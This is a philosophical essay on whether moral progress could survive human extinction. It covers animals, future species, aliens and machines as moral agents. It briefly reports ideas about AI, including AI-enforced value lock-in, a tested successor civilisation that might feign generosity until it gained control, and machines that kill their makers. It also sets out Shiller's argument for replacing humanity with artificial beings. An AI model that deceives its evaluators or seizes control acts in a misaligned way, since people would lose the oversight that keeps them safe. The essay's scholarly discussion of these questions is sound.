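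Buchanan and Powell distinguish three ways of understanding moral progress. The strictest requires people to use or improve their moral powers, which include having moral concepts, following moral arguments, caring about consistency and acting from moral motives. A weaker one also counts improvements that people bring about from other motives, such as self-interest. The weakest counts every desirable change, including a decline in parasites that humans did not cause. Buchanan and Powell reject the weakest because they want to separate moral progress from changes that are merely desirable.

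Historical examples show how much the strictest understanding of moral progress may exclude. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to the free men of the empire, and some historians suspect he did so to get more taxes and soldiers. The murder rate in Europe has fallen roughly fiftyfold since about 1450. If people at first killed less only because kings punished murder and trade made peace profitable, the early fall was a great improvement but did not come from anyone's moral powers. Later generations seem to have come to think it wrong to kill even strangers, and that change does meet the strictest standard.

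The weaker understanding mentions human motives, but other motives should not obviously be excluded. Foxes that eat disease-carrying mice act from hunger, much as Caracalla may have acted from greed. It would be odd to credit the foxes with moral progress, even though the other animals in the forest may be healthier as a result. The natural explanation is that Caracalla could have acted on moral reasons, even if he didn't, whereas the foxes could not. If so, both understandings that Buchanan and Powell accept require moral agents, though those agents need not be human.

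Someone who judges only by outcomes may reply that the label doesn't matter, because a deer without worms is equally well off whether a vet or a hard winter killed the worms. Albersmeier's term "axiological progress" fits this view, since it covers increases in value that no agent brings about. She points out that nice weather can make sentient beings happy, but she does not think we have to call it moral progress.

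The difference matters because another worm may spread after some mild winters, and nothing in the forest will recognize it as the same problem. People who had understood why the first worm was bad would have a reason to treat the second.

The case is harder if the deer slowly evolve resistance to the worm, because each generation inherits some protection from the one before and the improvement is steady and cumulative. Musschenga and Meynen (2021) say that a change counts as progress only if the later state is better overall and has causal links to the earlier one. An architect who makes random changes to a plan and happens to get a better house has made no progress in designing it. The deer's resistance has such links, so it may count as progress of some kind, but it isn't progress in anyone's moral understanding or conduct.

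### Progress as problem-solving

The philosopher Philip Kitcher starts from the idea that morality serves to overcome what he calls altruism failures, in which members of a group ignore one another's wishes or interests and cooperation suffers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, early humans depended on cooperation because they lived in small groups under harsh conditions between about 1.8 million and 10,000 years ago. They began to overcome altruism failures when they became able to commit themselves to a rule. A man who didn't want to share his meat might share it anyway because the rule required him to give weight to what others wanted.

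As groups grew, they developed more complicated rules, along with punishments and ideas of a good life. Kitcher sees moral progress as refining these tools so that they better solve the problems they address. He calls it "progress from" rather than "progress to" because it doesn't require an ideal to aim at, just as an engineer can make a bicycle safer without having a perfect bicycle in mind.

In later work, Kitcher treats a situation as a possible moral problem if some person or group resents it. He considers a solution justified if everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal conversation, where they were all fully informed and sympathised with one another. Slavery fails this test, since it is hard to imagine enslaved people endorsing it.

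Monkeys that fight over fruit have something like an altruism failure. If the trees then produce far more fruit, the fights may stop. Sauer and colleagues list Kitcher among those who accept a broad conception of moral progress, on which this change would count as progress. It is harder to see how it could count on Kitcher's problem-solving account, because the monkeys have not refined any rule or institution and will probably fight again the next time fruit is scarce.

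Extinction doesn't solve moral problems. If two villages have quarrelled over a well for a century and a flood drowns everyone in both, the quarrel is over but nobody has settled it. A problem is solved only if people who used to have it now live without it.

### A library with no readers

Suppose the last generation of humans engraves its best moral philosophy on metal plates, that all the arguments are sound, and that the plates are sealed in a dry vault. Then everyone dies, and the plates stay there for two million years.

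The vault contains true claims that nobody knows, just as a pamphlet defending slavery might survive with nobody left to believe it. No one understands a moral concept better because of the vault, and no one uses any moral power or solves any problem. The plates record progress that people made earlier.

We often say a library contains knowledge even when it is empty at night, but its readers will return in the morning. Nobody will return to the vault, so its plates may not count as knowledge in the same way. Even if they do, that knowledge cannot grow. A library from 1900 could have been free of moral mistakes and still have had no entry for sexual harassment. In their book, Buchanan and Powell say they think people are so fallible about morality that we should be wary of any account that permanently fixes the content of moral progress. The vault fixes it by default, because nobody can revise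 the plates.

### Good rules that nothing understands

The last people might also leave machines to run a large nature reserve. A solar-powered gate at every waterhole lets each animal drink its fill and gives a mild shock to any that tries to keep weaker ones away. The rule is fair and fewer animals die of thirst, but neither the animals nor the machines understand why it is good.

The stags at the waterhole follow the rule very well in their outward behaviour. But Buchanan and Powell say that better compliance with moral norms means more than behaviour, and that conformity produced by outside pressure alone isn't moral progress in the full sense. The stags are like people who refrain from murder only because they are afraid of hanging. Sauer and colleagues mention that moral motives also have a practical advantage, since people who follow norms of their own accord need fewer punishments.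 The stags follow the rule only because of the shocks, so the gates will have to keep giving them indefinitely.

On Moody-Adams's account, the reserve deserves some credit, since its gates put somebody's understanding of fairness into practice. But that understanding belonged to the builders, who made the progress when they designed the gates. The gates can go on doing good long after that, just as a bomb with a hundred-year timer can do its damage long after the wrongdoing is over.

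The system can't detect when its rule stops being a good one. A new disease might spread between animals that drink side by side, so that sharing a waterhole kills more of them than thirst used to. A warden would see that the rule was there to keep the animals alive and would change it, but the gates would keep enforcing it. On Buchanan and Powell's account, moral progress is open-ended because we can reflect on our norms and revise them. A machine that understood the rule's purpose and could change the rule for that reason would be close to a moral agent, so the reserve would no longer be a clear case of a world without agents.

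### New readers after two million years

Now suppose a new species of moral agents digs up the vault and learns to read the plates. They come to understand why the arguments against slavery are good, and they free their captives. Some of them then notice a wrong that the human authors missed. With these changes, moral progress has resumed after a very long interruption.

It makes sense to call this one interrupted process. Albersmeier assumes that progress is a change in something that persists through the change, and here a body of argument persists on the plates. Musschenga and Meynen require causal links between earlier and later states, and the new agents hold their beliefs partly because of what humans wrote. If the vault had collapsed and the new agents had reached the same conclusions by themselves, their progress would have been just as real, but it would have been a separate process.

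There is no moral progress during the gap, but no regress either, since nobody in it has worse beliefs or behaves worse than people did before.

For the link to work, the plates must survive, and their readers must be able to recognise moral reasons and share some of our moral ideas. If Moody-Adams is right that people cannot take in wholly new moral concepts, readers whose ideas were too different would not understand the text. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel suggests a further obstacle. He thinks that people living under feudalism could not have grasped the reasons for political liberalism, including freedom of religion, however well they reasoned, because they lacked a modern understanding of the state and the individual. A species that lived in small clans might likewise take centuries to see the point of the chapter on religious freedom.

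The readers would also have to treat the plates as arguments. If they obeyed the plates as the commands of a vanished god, they might behave better, but they would only be copying the humans' conclusions. Buchanan and Powell count it as moral progress when people recognise that morality involves giving reasons, and that "because God commands it" is not enough. Readers who simply obeyed would not have made this kind of progress.

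Beliefs can pass from humans to later agents more easily than institutions can. A code of law engraved on metal may survive, but the courts, the trained judges and the habit of telling the truth under oath would be gone. The new agents would have to build these themselves, even if they agreed with every word of the code.

### Kant on reason in the species

Ordinary moral progress depends on a similar link over a much shorter distance, because every generation dies and every baby is born without moral beliefs. In his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim*, Immanuel Kant argued that human reason can develop fully only in the species, not in the individual. People develop reason through trial, practice and teaching, and nobody lives long enough to finish, so each generation has to pass on what it has learned. Kant found it puzzling that earlier generations should work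 on a building that only later ones would live in, but he thought this was unavoidable for a species that is immortal while all its members die.

He attributed this development to what he called unsocial sociability, people's desire to dominate one another combined with their need for one another's company. The resulting conflicts push them to use reason to control their passions and live together as equals. Peaceful institutions help, and Kant hoped for a federation of republics that would rarely go to war. He wrote that history could be regarded as the completion of "a hidden plan of nature", which sounds as though success is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia favours a more modest reading, which it describes as disputed. On this reading, people should act as if nature had such a plan, so that they can hope and act responsibly, but whether humanity becomes free depends on what they do.

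If the species is not immortal, the work may stop halfway. Moynihan reports that Kant worried about a catastrophe that would "push aside the human species", and thought that without humans the whole creation would be "a mere waste". Kant would have expected no progress from the deer, because he believed that instinct alone governs animals and that they cannot set their own ends, so they have no reason to develop over the generations. The vault could replace a missing generation of teachers, but only if beings able to learn from it eventually appeared.

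### The ancient view that nothing is lost for good

Many ancient thinkers would have considered the vault unnecessary. Aristotle believed that people had probably perfected and lost every art and science infinitely many times, so almost everything had already been discovered. Plato described knowledge as a kind of remembering. Moynihan traces such views to a broader belief that every possibility eventually comes about. On this view, if people forgot why slavery is wrong, someone would one day rediscover the reason.

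The view is comforting about loss but leaves little room for progress. If all moral knowledge has already come and gone many times, the best a reformer can do is return her society to a level that others reached long ago, and the next collapse will undo her work. Parfit quoted a similar modern view, that there can be no progress in ethics because everything has already been said. He disagreed because he thought people had only recently begun to study ethics without religion.

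Physics gives one reason to reject the ancient view. In 1865 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius argued that the universe runs down towards a state in which nothing more can change, rather than going through endless cycles. There may therefore not be infinite time to find things again. Even infinite time would not be enough, because a process can go on for ever without producing every possible result, just as an ordinary clock that never stopped would never strike thirteen. Whether anyone recovers lost moral knowledge depends on whether new agents appear and what they are like.

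### Could new agents recover moral knowledge from scratch?

If new agents appear after the plates have rusted away, moral realists still have some reason for optimism. If slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, the new agents could discover that again, just as they could prove again that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that reasoning leads people away from loyalty to their own group and towards equal consideration of everyone's interests. If so, it might lead other reasoning beings the same way.

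Torture, slavery and colonial rule have declined sharply over the last few centuries. Michael Huemer, another realist, argues that the best explanation of this broad shift towards liberal values is that the values are true. However, human societies have traded with, conquered and copied one another, so they did not reach these values independently. If two species reached the same values without ever meeting, that would be much stronger evidence that the values are true.

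Even if there are moral truths, a new intelligent species might not discover them. Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, argue that humans who detect signs of threat from other groups while growing up tend to develop a morality that excludes outsiders. A new species with similarly flexible minds might keep such a morality for as long as its world was dangerous. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson adds that power without accountability blinds people to the wrongs they do, and that better arguments seldom change this. In her view, British abolition and the American civil rights movement succeeded partly because protest forced people to think again. A new species might therefore be able to reason its way to moral truths and still keep slaves for thousands of years.

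Nagel's version of realism suggests that they would recover some moral knowledge sooner than other moral knowledge. He thinks reasoning alone can show that pain is bad and that it is wrong for one person to have absolute power over another, but that the reasons for free expression become available only after a history something like ours. Concepts such as genocide and sexual harassment are also recent. Matthew Congdon's *Moral Articulation*, discussed in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, examines how such concepts develop, which raises the question of whether the moral facts they describe were there all along. Whole peoples were massacred before the word "genocide" existed, but it may take a particular history for anyone to recognize such massacres as a distinct kind of crime.

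A constructivist such as Street, who thinks that reasons come from what valuers already value, would first ask what the new agents cared about. If they were social animals that hated pain and resented bullies, they might well arrive at many of the moral beliefs that humans held. If they instead descended from ants and valued the colony but cared nothing for its members, they could examine their values without making a mistake and never conclude that it was wrong to work a member to death. A realist can say that they have missed an important reason not to do this, but Street would have to say that they have no such reason. Some constructivists, especially followers of Kant, think that certain values follow from being a rational agent, so they can expect more agreement between species.

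In Kitcher's view, the new agents would reinvent moral tools rather than rediscover moral facts. If they lived in groups and depended on cooperation, they would face altruism failures and would probably invent rules about sharing and violence. A species of solitary hunters would have fewer such problems and might never need many of our rules.

On any of these views, some moral knowledge would be lost. New agents might work out that slavery is wrong, but they could not learn by reasoning alone that ships once carried millions of people across the Atlantic in chains, or what those people said about it afterwards.

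## Whether machines or other species could replace humans as moral agents

The candidates to replace humans as moral agents are animals already on Earth, a species that evolves later, visitors from another star system, and machines. A full replacement would have to be able to do wrong, recognize that it had been wrong, and change its behavior for that reason. Some candidates may be able to do wrong but unable to correct themselves in this way.

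### Animals with moral motives

Eleanor, the matriarch of an elephant family, collapsed and could not stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, got her back on her feet and gently pushed her to make her walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace cried out, tried and failed to lift her, and stayed beside her for an hour as night fell.

Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* ("Can Animals Be Moral?"), uses the episode to argue that the division into moral agents and moral patients is incomplete. He calls a being a moral subject if moral considerations at least sometimes motivate it to act. A moral agent must also be responsible for its motives and actions. To show that a being can act on a motive without being responsible for it, he imagines that his wife has secretly hypnotised him, so that he feels an irresistible desire to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud".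 The desire motivates him, but he deserves no credit for the clean floor. Similarly, compassion might move Grace without making her praiseworthy. Rowlands claims only that the concept of a moral motive doesn't rule out compassion, not that he knows what moved her.

Rowlands bases his account of moral motives on emotions. Suppose Smith is indignant because Jones snubbed him. If Smith deserved the snub, his indignation is misplaced, so it is fitting only if the moral claim "Jones was wrong to snub me" is true. Rowlands thinks a creature can have an emotion that depends on a moral claim in this way even if it could never think that claim. The elephant Grace's distress at Eleanor's suffering is fitting only if that suffering is bad, whether or not Grace has any concept of badness.

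Followers of Kant object that this is too easy. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out that an animal can find something frightening, while a person can also notice that she is afraid and ask whether she ought to run. For Korsgaard, a creature that can't ask this question has no control over its motives, and that control is the essence of morality. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, reports Rowlands's reply that the appeal to control leads to a regress. If a creature's motives can control it, its thoughts about those motives presumably can too.

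Rowlands still refuses to hold animals responsible. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, he compares doing so to the medieval practice of trying animals in court and executing those found guilty. Delon doubts that Rowlands can credit animals with moral motives while denying that they are responsible. One prominent theory holds people responsible for the good will, ill will or indifference that their actions show, whether or not they deliberated. We praise and blame people for much that they do out of habit. A dog in Chile once weaved through motorway traffic to drag an injured dog to safety. If he acted out of real concern, the theory seems to make him praiseworthy. If we reply that praise requires reflection, it is hard to explain why a moral motive doesn't require it too, so animals are either less moral than Rowlands says or more responsible.

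Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, holds animals more responsible than Rowlands does. Ring argues that Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some humans can aim at. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, takes a position between Ring's and Rowlands's. She thinks animals have some control because they can unconsciously select among their motives, but lack full responsibility because they are not aware of their reasons as reasons.

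If Ring is right, human extinction would not completely end wrongdoing. A chimpanzee that torments a weaker one might do a minor wrong, but chimpanzees don't commit wrongs on the scale of the slave trade.

Moral progress is much harder to find among animals. According to Delon, some animals live by norms particular to their group and sometimes punish those who break them. A herd of elephants might become kinder over many generations because its members felt more compassion, and this could generously be called a small improvement in conduct from moral motives. But no elephant could ask whether elephants should also help an injured buffalo, conclude that the herd had been wrong to walk past one, and teach the calves why. If a long drought made the herd harsher again, none of its members would know that elephants had once behaved better.

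### How long a new species might take

The descendants of today's animals might replace humans as moral agents, even though elephants can't. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the brightening Sun will make complex life on Earth impossible in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. Vertebrates have lived on land for about 340 million years. If evolution started again from the first land vertebrates and kept the same pace, it would have time to produce something like us at least twice. Starting from apes, it might need only a few million years.

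This comparison is too hopeful because it estimates the pace of evolution from the only case we know produced intelligence. The physicist Brandon Carter explained the difficulty in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated processes, so it would be a strange coincidence if they usually took about the same time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should have appeared when Earth was far younger. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, so most planets run out of time and only the few exceptions have observers.

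In his model, intelligence depends on a series of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole time available. If thousands of anglers each had one day to catch four rare fish in a set order, and each fish usually took months to catch, nearly all of them would fail. Among the few who succeeded, the catches would tend to be fairly evenly spaced, and on average the last fish would come with a fifth of the day left. In general, with *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*, and when they are all completed, the time left over averages the total divided by *n* + 1.

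We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from the time the Earth has left. Carter assumed about five billion years and estimated one or two steps. Later climate models reduced the time left to about one billion years. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in all, then 5.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) = 1, which makes *n* about 4.5. Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Hanson showed in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) that the gaps between the steps should be similar to the time remaining. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, which roughly fits.

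Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used fossil dates to estimate how improbable each step towards intelligence was. They allowed the expected wait for a step to be anything from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to ten billion billion years, and gave every order of magnitude in that range equal weight. They then corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded. With three steps (life, complex cells and intelligence), they found only about a 0.2% probability that a planet like ours has more than a 1 in 100 chance of producing intelligence.

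This result comes partly from the starting assumptions, which put only 27% of the probability on such rates before the model used any dates. It also depends heavily on the upper limit for each step's expected wait. If that limit were 40 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that a planet like ours had a better than 1 in 10 chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a limit that low unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about how life or complex cells began.

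Their calculation also starts from a lifeless planet. After human extinction, the Earth would still have complex cells and, in most scenarios, plenty of animals with brains, so only the last step would need repeating. Suppose a billion years remain and the chance of that step stays constant. A new intelligent species then has about a 63% chance of evolving in time if the expected wait is one billion years, about 10% if it is ten billion, and 0.1% if it is a trillion. We can't infer the expected wait from when humans evolved, because very long waits also fit the evidence in the selection-corrected model.

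*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may be no hard steps at all. On this account, humans arrived late because the Earth was unfit for them for most of its history. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The air reached such levels reliably only around 400 million years ago, so nothing like us could have lived here for roughly the first 91% of the Earth's history. The other steps may also have become possible only once conditions were suitable.

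Events that seem to have happened only once may not have been improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving fossils. Or the first species to succeed may have occupied the niche and kept rivals out, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals. Crows use tools, and so do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny marine worm. If our presence prevents a second technological species from evolving, our extinction would remove that obstacle.

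However, nobody occupied that niche for most of the 400 million years before humans, even though there was already enough oxygen. Mills and colleagues mention that an earlier industrial civilisation might have left no recognisable trace, but that possibility isn't evidence that one existed. The simplest reading is that even a suitable planet full of clever animals can go a very long time without producing a species that builds telescopes. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made two late steps in their model wait for oxygen, more than 60% of the probability still fell on rates that gave intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving.

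Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. A third possible explanation is that frequent catastrophes kept setting evolution back. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* incorporates this idea into a more general version of Carter's model. A new intelligent species is therefore a real possibility, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is.

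Intelligence in this literature usually means language or technology, and neither guarantees moral agency. Still, members of a species that built radio telescopes would presumably have to teach their young, rely on one another's word and correct one another's mistakes. Beings that could do all this could probably recognise moral reasons, and could then do wrong on as large a scale as humans have. Their moral progress might have to start from nothing unless they found something like the vault of engraved plates.

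### Visitors from another star

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think we may be the only civilisation in the observable universe. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver reviewed their paper in *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference. According to a letter in the same journal, he seems to accept their estimate for Earth but denies that we can infer anything from it about other planets, because we have no good reason to think that evolution elsewhere goes through the same transitions.

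As Mills and colleagues explain, even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is around 100 times older than that. We see no sign that anyone has done so, which is weak evidence that nobody nearby can. If thoughtful aliens exist, human extinction is less of a loss to the universe, but they don't replace humans, because their moral history would have gone on with or without us. They would do so only if they came here, looked after the animals or learned from what we left.

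### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Machines could replace humans much sooner than a new species could, and Ord estimates that they are the largest single threat to humanity. Whether they could be moral agents is disputed.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders defended an undemanding standard for moral agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can adapt its own rules. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. It needn't be alive, conscious or free. They distinguish being accountable for good or evil, which means being its source, from being responsible in a way that deserves blame. People might repair or delete a harmful program without thinking it deserved to suffer.

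By this standard, the automatic gates at the waterhole would become moral agents if they learned from experience which shocks kept the most animals alive. They still couldn't recognise a moral reason, so part of the dispute is about how to use the term "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders are right that a system without a mind can be the immediate source of terrible harm, but that doesn't show that it could continue moral progress.

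Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that moral agency requires feeling. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms, like zombies, have no experiences and so are not moral agents. She argues that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it is to hurt someone. An algorithm that feels nothing can have a list of values weighted by importance, but it can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

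Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can plainly understand that it is wrong to burn someone. Véliz could answer that they have felt grief, fear or loneliness and can reason from those. The philosopher David Chalmers devised a harder case for her, which Mogensen discusses in an interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin. Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious and have sophisticated intellectual and moral desires but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He and Mogensen use the case to ask whether such beings matter morally, and both think it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. The case also bears on moral agency. If a Vulcan keeps a promise because he sees that he owes it, even though doing so badly sets back his projects, he seems to act for a moral reason. If so, moral agency doesn't require the capacity to suffer,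 though it may require consciousness.

Mogensen considers whether machines could be autonomous, meaning able to direct their lives by rational reflection. Many philosophers think this requires desires about one's own desires, as when a dieter wishes he did not want cake. Some think it also depends on how one acquired one's values. If someone sent tiny robots into a woman's brain to give her a stranger's values, she might pursue them rationally and still not be autonomous. Developers shape the values of today's language models partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Mogensen worries that this may count as manipulation, but he isn't sure how it differs from the way parents instil values in their children. He also suspects that autonomy might require consciousness, because rational agents need justified beliefs and conscious experience may be what justifies them.

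A machine civilisation that kept improving its own rules might or might not be making moral progress, depending on whether moral agency requires feeling. If Véliz is right that feeling is necessary, and the machines felt nothing, a million years of fairer rules would be like the deer's growing resistance to worms, steady and cumulative but with no one who understood why it was good. If feeling is unnecessary, those years might contain more moral progress than all of human history.

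### Tests of moral reasoning in AI systems

Experiments on current systems give mixed evidence. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When the dilemma was whether to break a moral rule to bring about a better result, the models showed a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did.

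A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was put. A model might therefore advise against breaking a rule when asked whether to break it, and against keeping the same rule when asked whether to keep it. The human participants showed no such bias. The same patterns appeared with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared versions of a model and traced the biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

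If a system's verdict depends on whether "yes" or "no" means breaking the rule, the system doesn't seem to be responding to the reasons on either side. But this study tested models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o, and better training may fix the problem.

Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column for the New York Times. American readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. These ratings measure how the advice seemed to readers, and someone who had memorised many good advice columns might do just as well without caring whether anyone took the advice.

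Even perfect answers to moral questions would not settle whether a system is a moral agent, because a system trained on what thoughtful people have written can learn what they would say. If a system found a moral mistake that all its trainers shared, changed their minds by explaining it, and then behaved differently when nobody was checking, that would be better evidence, and good evidence that it could carry on moral progress. Véliz could still deny that it understood what it had done.

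### Suffering digital minds

Machines might also be moral patients. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that a powerful civilisation might create vast numbers of digital minds as tools, such as robots that can feel or simulated people for experiments and entertainment. These minds could far outnumber the agents in charge. If a civilisation ran a trillion of them and one in a thousand was suffering severely, a billion would be in agony at any moment.

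People built factory farms without hating chickens, and a civilisation that cared nothing for its digital workers might likewise make them suffer simply because suffering made them work harder. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are still fairly optimistic, because an engineer designing a mind could leave out pains that animals evolved to feel, and designers with even slight concern for their tools might make them happy. They add that some agents might deliberately fill computers with blissful minds, and they expect far fewer to create minds in order to torment them. But this optimism assumes some concern for others, which a machine civilisation that had killed its makers might lack.

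Whether such a civilisation would contain a bad outcome, wrongdoing or both depends on who runs it and what its minds can feel.

| | The digital minds can suffer | The digital minds feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agents run the civilisation | A terrible outcome, and wrongdoing if they could have prevented it | Possible wrongdoing, if they enslave machines that are autonomous |
| Nothing in charge can respond to moral reasons | A terrible outcome, with any wrongdoing on the part of whoever built the system | Neither |

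Mogensen suggests that we might have a duty not to interfere with an autonomous being's choices even if nothing could make its life better or worse. If so, a society of machines could commit something like slavery without causing any pain.

There may also be no fact about which column of the table applies. Mogensen imagines a man who each morning sees from his cabin a blurred shape moving on a distant mountain and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shapes have always been deer. Then scientists release a robot deer that looks the same from the cabin, and the man has the same thought. He never decided whether "one of those" meant living deer or anything with that appearance, so perhaps nothing settles whether he is right. Our idea of pain might be just as unspecific. We have always pointed to a feeling without knowing whether we meant a state of the brain or a pattern of computation that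 a machine could share. If so, nobody could discover whether a civilisation of computers was full of suffering, however much they learned about how it worked.

### Values that never change

Human tyrannies eventually fail because rulers die, their heirs reinterpret the founding doctrine, and subjects rebel. Russell relied on this in 1958 when he argued that even a worldwide despotism would be better than extinction.

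A despotism of machines might never end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AI able to do everything humans can would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Computers can store many copies of a text and correct errors in one by comparing it with the others. An institution could also keep a digital mind that understood its original goals and consult it whenever their meaning was in doubt. If loyal AI systems also did the work of officials and soldiers, nobody would be left to rebel. The institution would need enough power to defeat any rival on Earth, but once it had that, perhaps only something like an alien civilisation could dislodge it.

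The argument assumes that engineers can give such systems lasting goals and that a single institution or alliance becomes dominant. Machine societies that competed with one another might change as much as human ones have. But if lock-in did happen, it could produce both kinds of catastrophe. If the locked-in values treated digital minds as property, for example, the suffering would last as long as the institution did, and so would the wrongdoing if its machines were moral agents.

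Lock-in would also stop moral progress, even among machines that could follow a moral argument. If one of them concluded that the digital workers deserved better, the institution would restore it from an earlier copy, erasing that conclusion. It is doubtful whether a machine that can never act on the moral reasons it recognises is responsible for its actions. Even if the institution's designers died a million years earlier, most of the blame seems to belong to them.

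Values can become hard to change without becoming permanent. Mogensen notes that people in the early twentieth century would probably have thought factory farming wrong if they had foreseen it, yet it is now an established industry and difficult to dismantle. He suggests that the treatment of digital minds could become entrenched in a similar way, though it would be easier to reverse than human extinction.

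### The case for machine successors

Some philosophers think a machine civilisation could be so much better than ours that we should welcome it. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), starts from a principle that many people accept when they think about climate change, which is that we have a strong moral reason to make fairly small sacrifices if they would give future generations a much better world. He thinks we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, which would let us give them much better lives than humans have. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that these beings can have the Earth's resources.

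Many readers will feel that the principle's meaning has changed during the argument. Parents who save for their grandchildren don't think it would be even better to have no grandchildren and leave the money to happier strangers. Someone who judges only by total wellbeing will reply that it makes no difference whose lives are good, but she should still worry about whether the new beings would feel anything. If there is a 30% chance that they wouldn't, and only experiences have value, their lives would have to be more than 1.4 times as good as ours to match the expected value of our lives. Shiller's conclusion also requires that humans use up resources that machines would use better. A few million people on one continent might use very little of what the machines need, and they would be there if anything went wrong.

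In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers successors that nobody intended. He distinguishes being aligned from being a good successor, which people often confuse. An AI is aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, and it is a good successor if we should be happy for it to shape the future in our place. An unaligned AI could still be a good successor, just as a daughter can ignore her parents' wishes and live admirably.

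Christiano rejects the idea that we should be pleased with whatever our machines choose to do. He thinks people drawn to this idea are comparing AI to children, when they could just as accurately compare it to corporations. He also discusses a test based on reciprocity, in which humans could evolve a civilisation inside a simulation and hand over the future to it only if its members would have done the same for beings like us. The test rewards generosity, a good quality in a successor, but a civilisation that guessed it was being tested might be generous only until it had control.

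Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a future shaped by human values would be better, on nearly every moral view, than one run by an AI with arbitrary goals. We would endorse only a tiny fraction of possible goals, so an AI with randomly chosen goals would probably want things that seem pointless to us. They expect indifference to be much more common than malice, but an indifferent AI could still fill a world with tools that suffer. They make a similar argument about a later species or aliens, since what we would value after reflection may depend partly on human culture and the human brain. That argument is weaker, because a species whose members raise young and depend on one another might come to care about many of the same things we do. An AI trained on human writing would not have arbitrary goals either, though training might still fail to make it care about anyone.

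If Mogensen's worry about manipulation is justified, people who wanted good successors would also face a difficult choice. If they fixed the machines' values in detail, the machines might not be autonomous enough to count as moral agents. They could instead let the machines form their own values, but with no assurance that these would be good. Parents face a milder version of this choice, since the whole future doesn't depend on how one child turns out.

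## Whether moral progress is a reason to keep moral agents in existence

Suppose everyone alive today freely decides not to have children. They close the factory farms and look after one another in old age, and the last of them dies peacefully about a century from now. Nobody has suffered much or died early. But moral progress has stopped, perhaps for good, and someone might think this was reason enough to have had children.

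In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Philosophers similarly distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death, but theories differ on whether Being Extinct is bad.

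- On equivalence views, Being Extinct is neither good nor bad, so all the badness of extinction lies in how it happens.
- On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad too, because of what the world then lacks.
- On pro-extinctionist views, such as Benatar's, Being Extinct is better than carrying on.

Torres holds an equivalence view, on which it would be no misfortune if people died out peacefully by not having children. Sidgwick, by contrast, thought a universal refusal to have children would be a crime, though he saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy. Anyone who wants to keep moral agents in existence for the sake of moral progress also holds a further-loss view, because progress stops however peacefully people die out.

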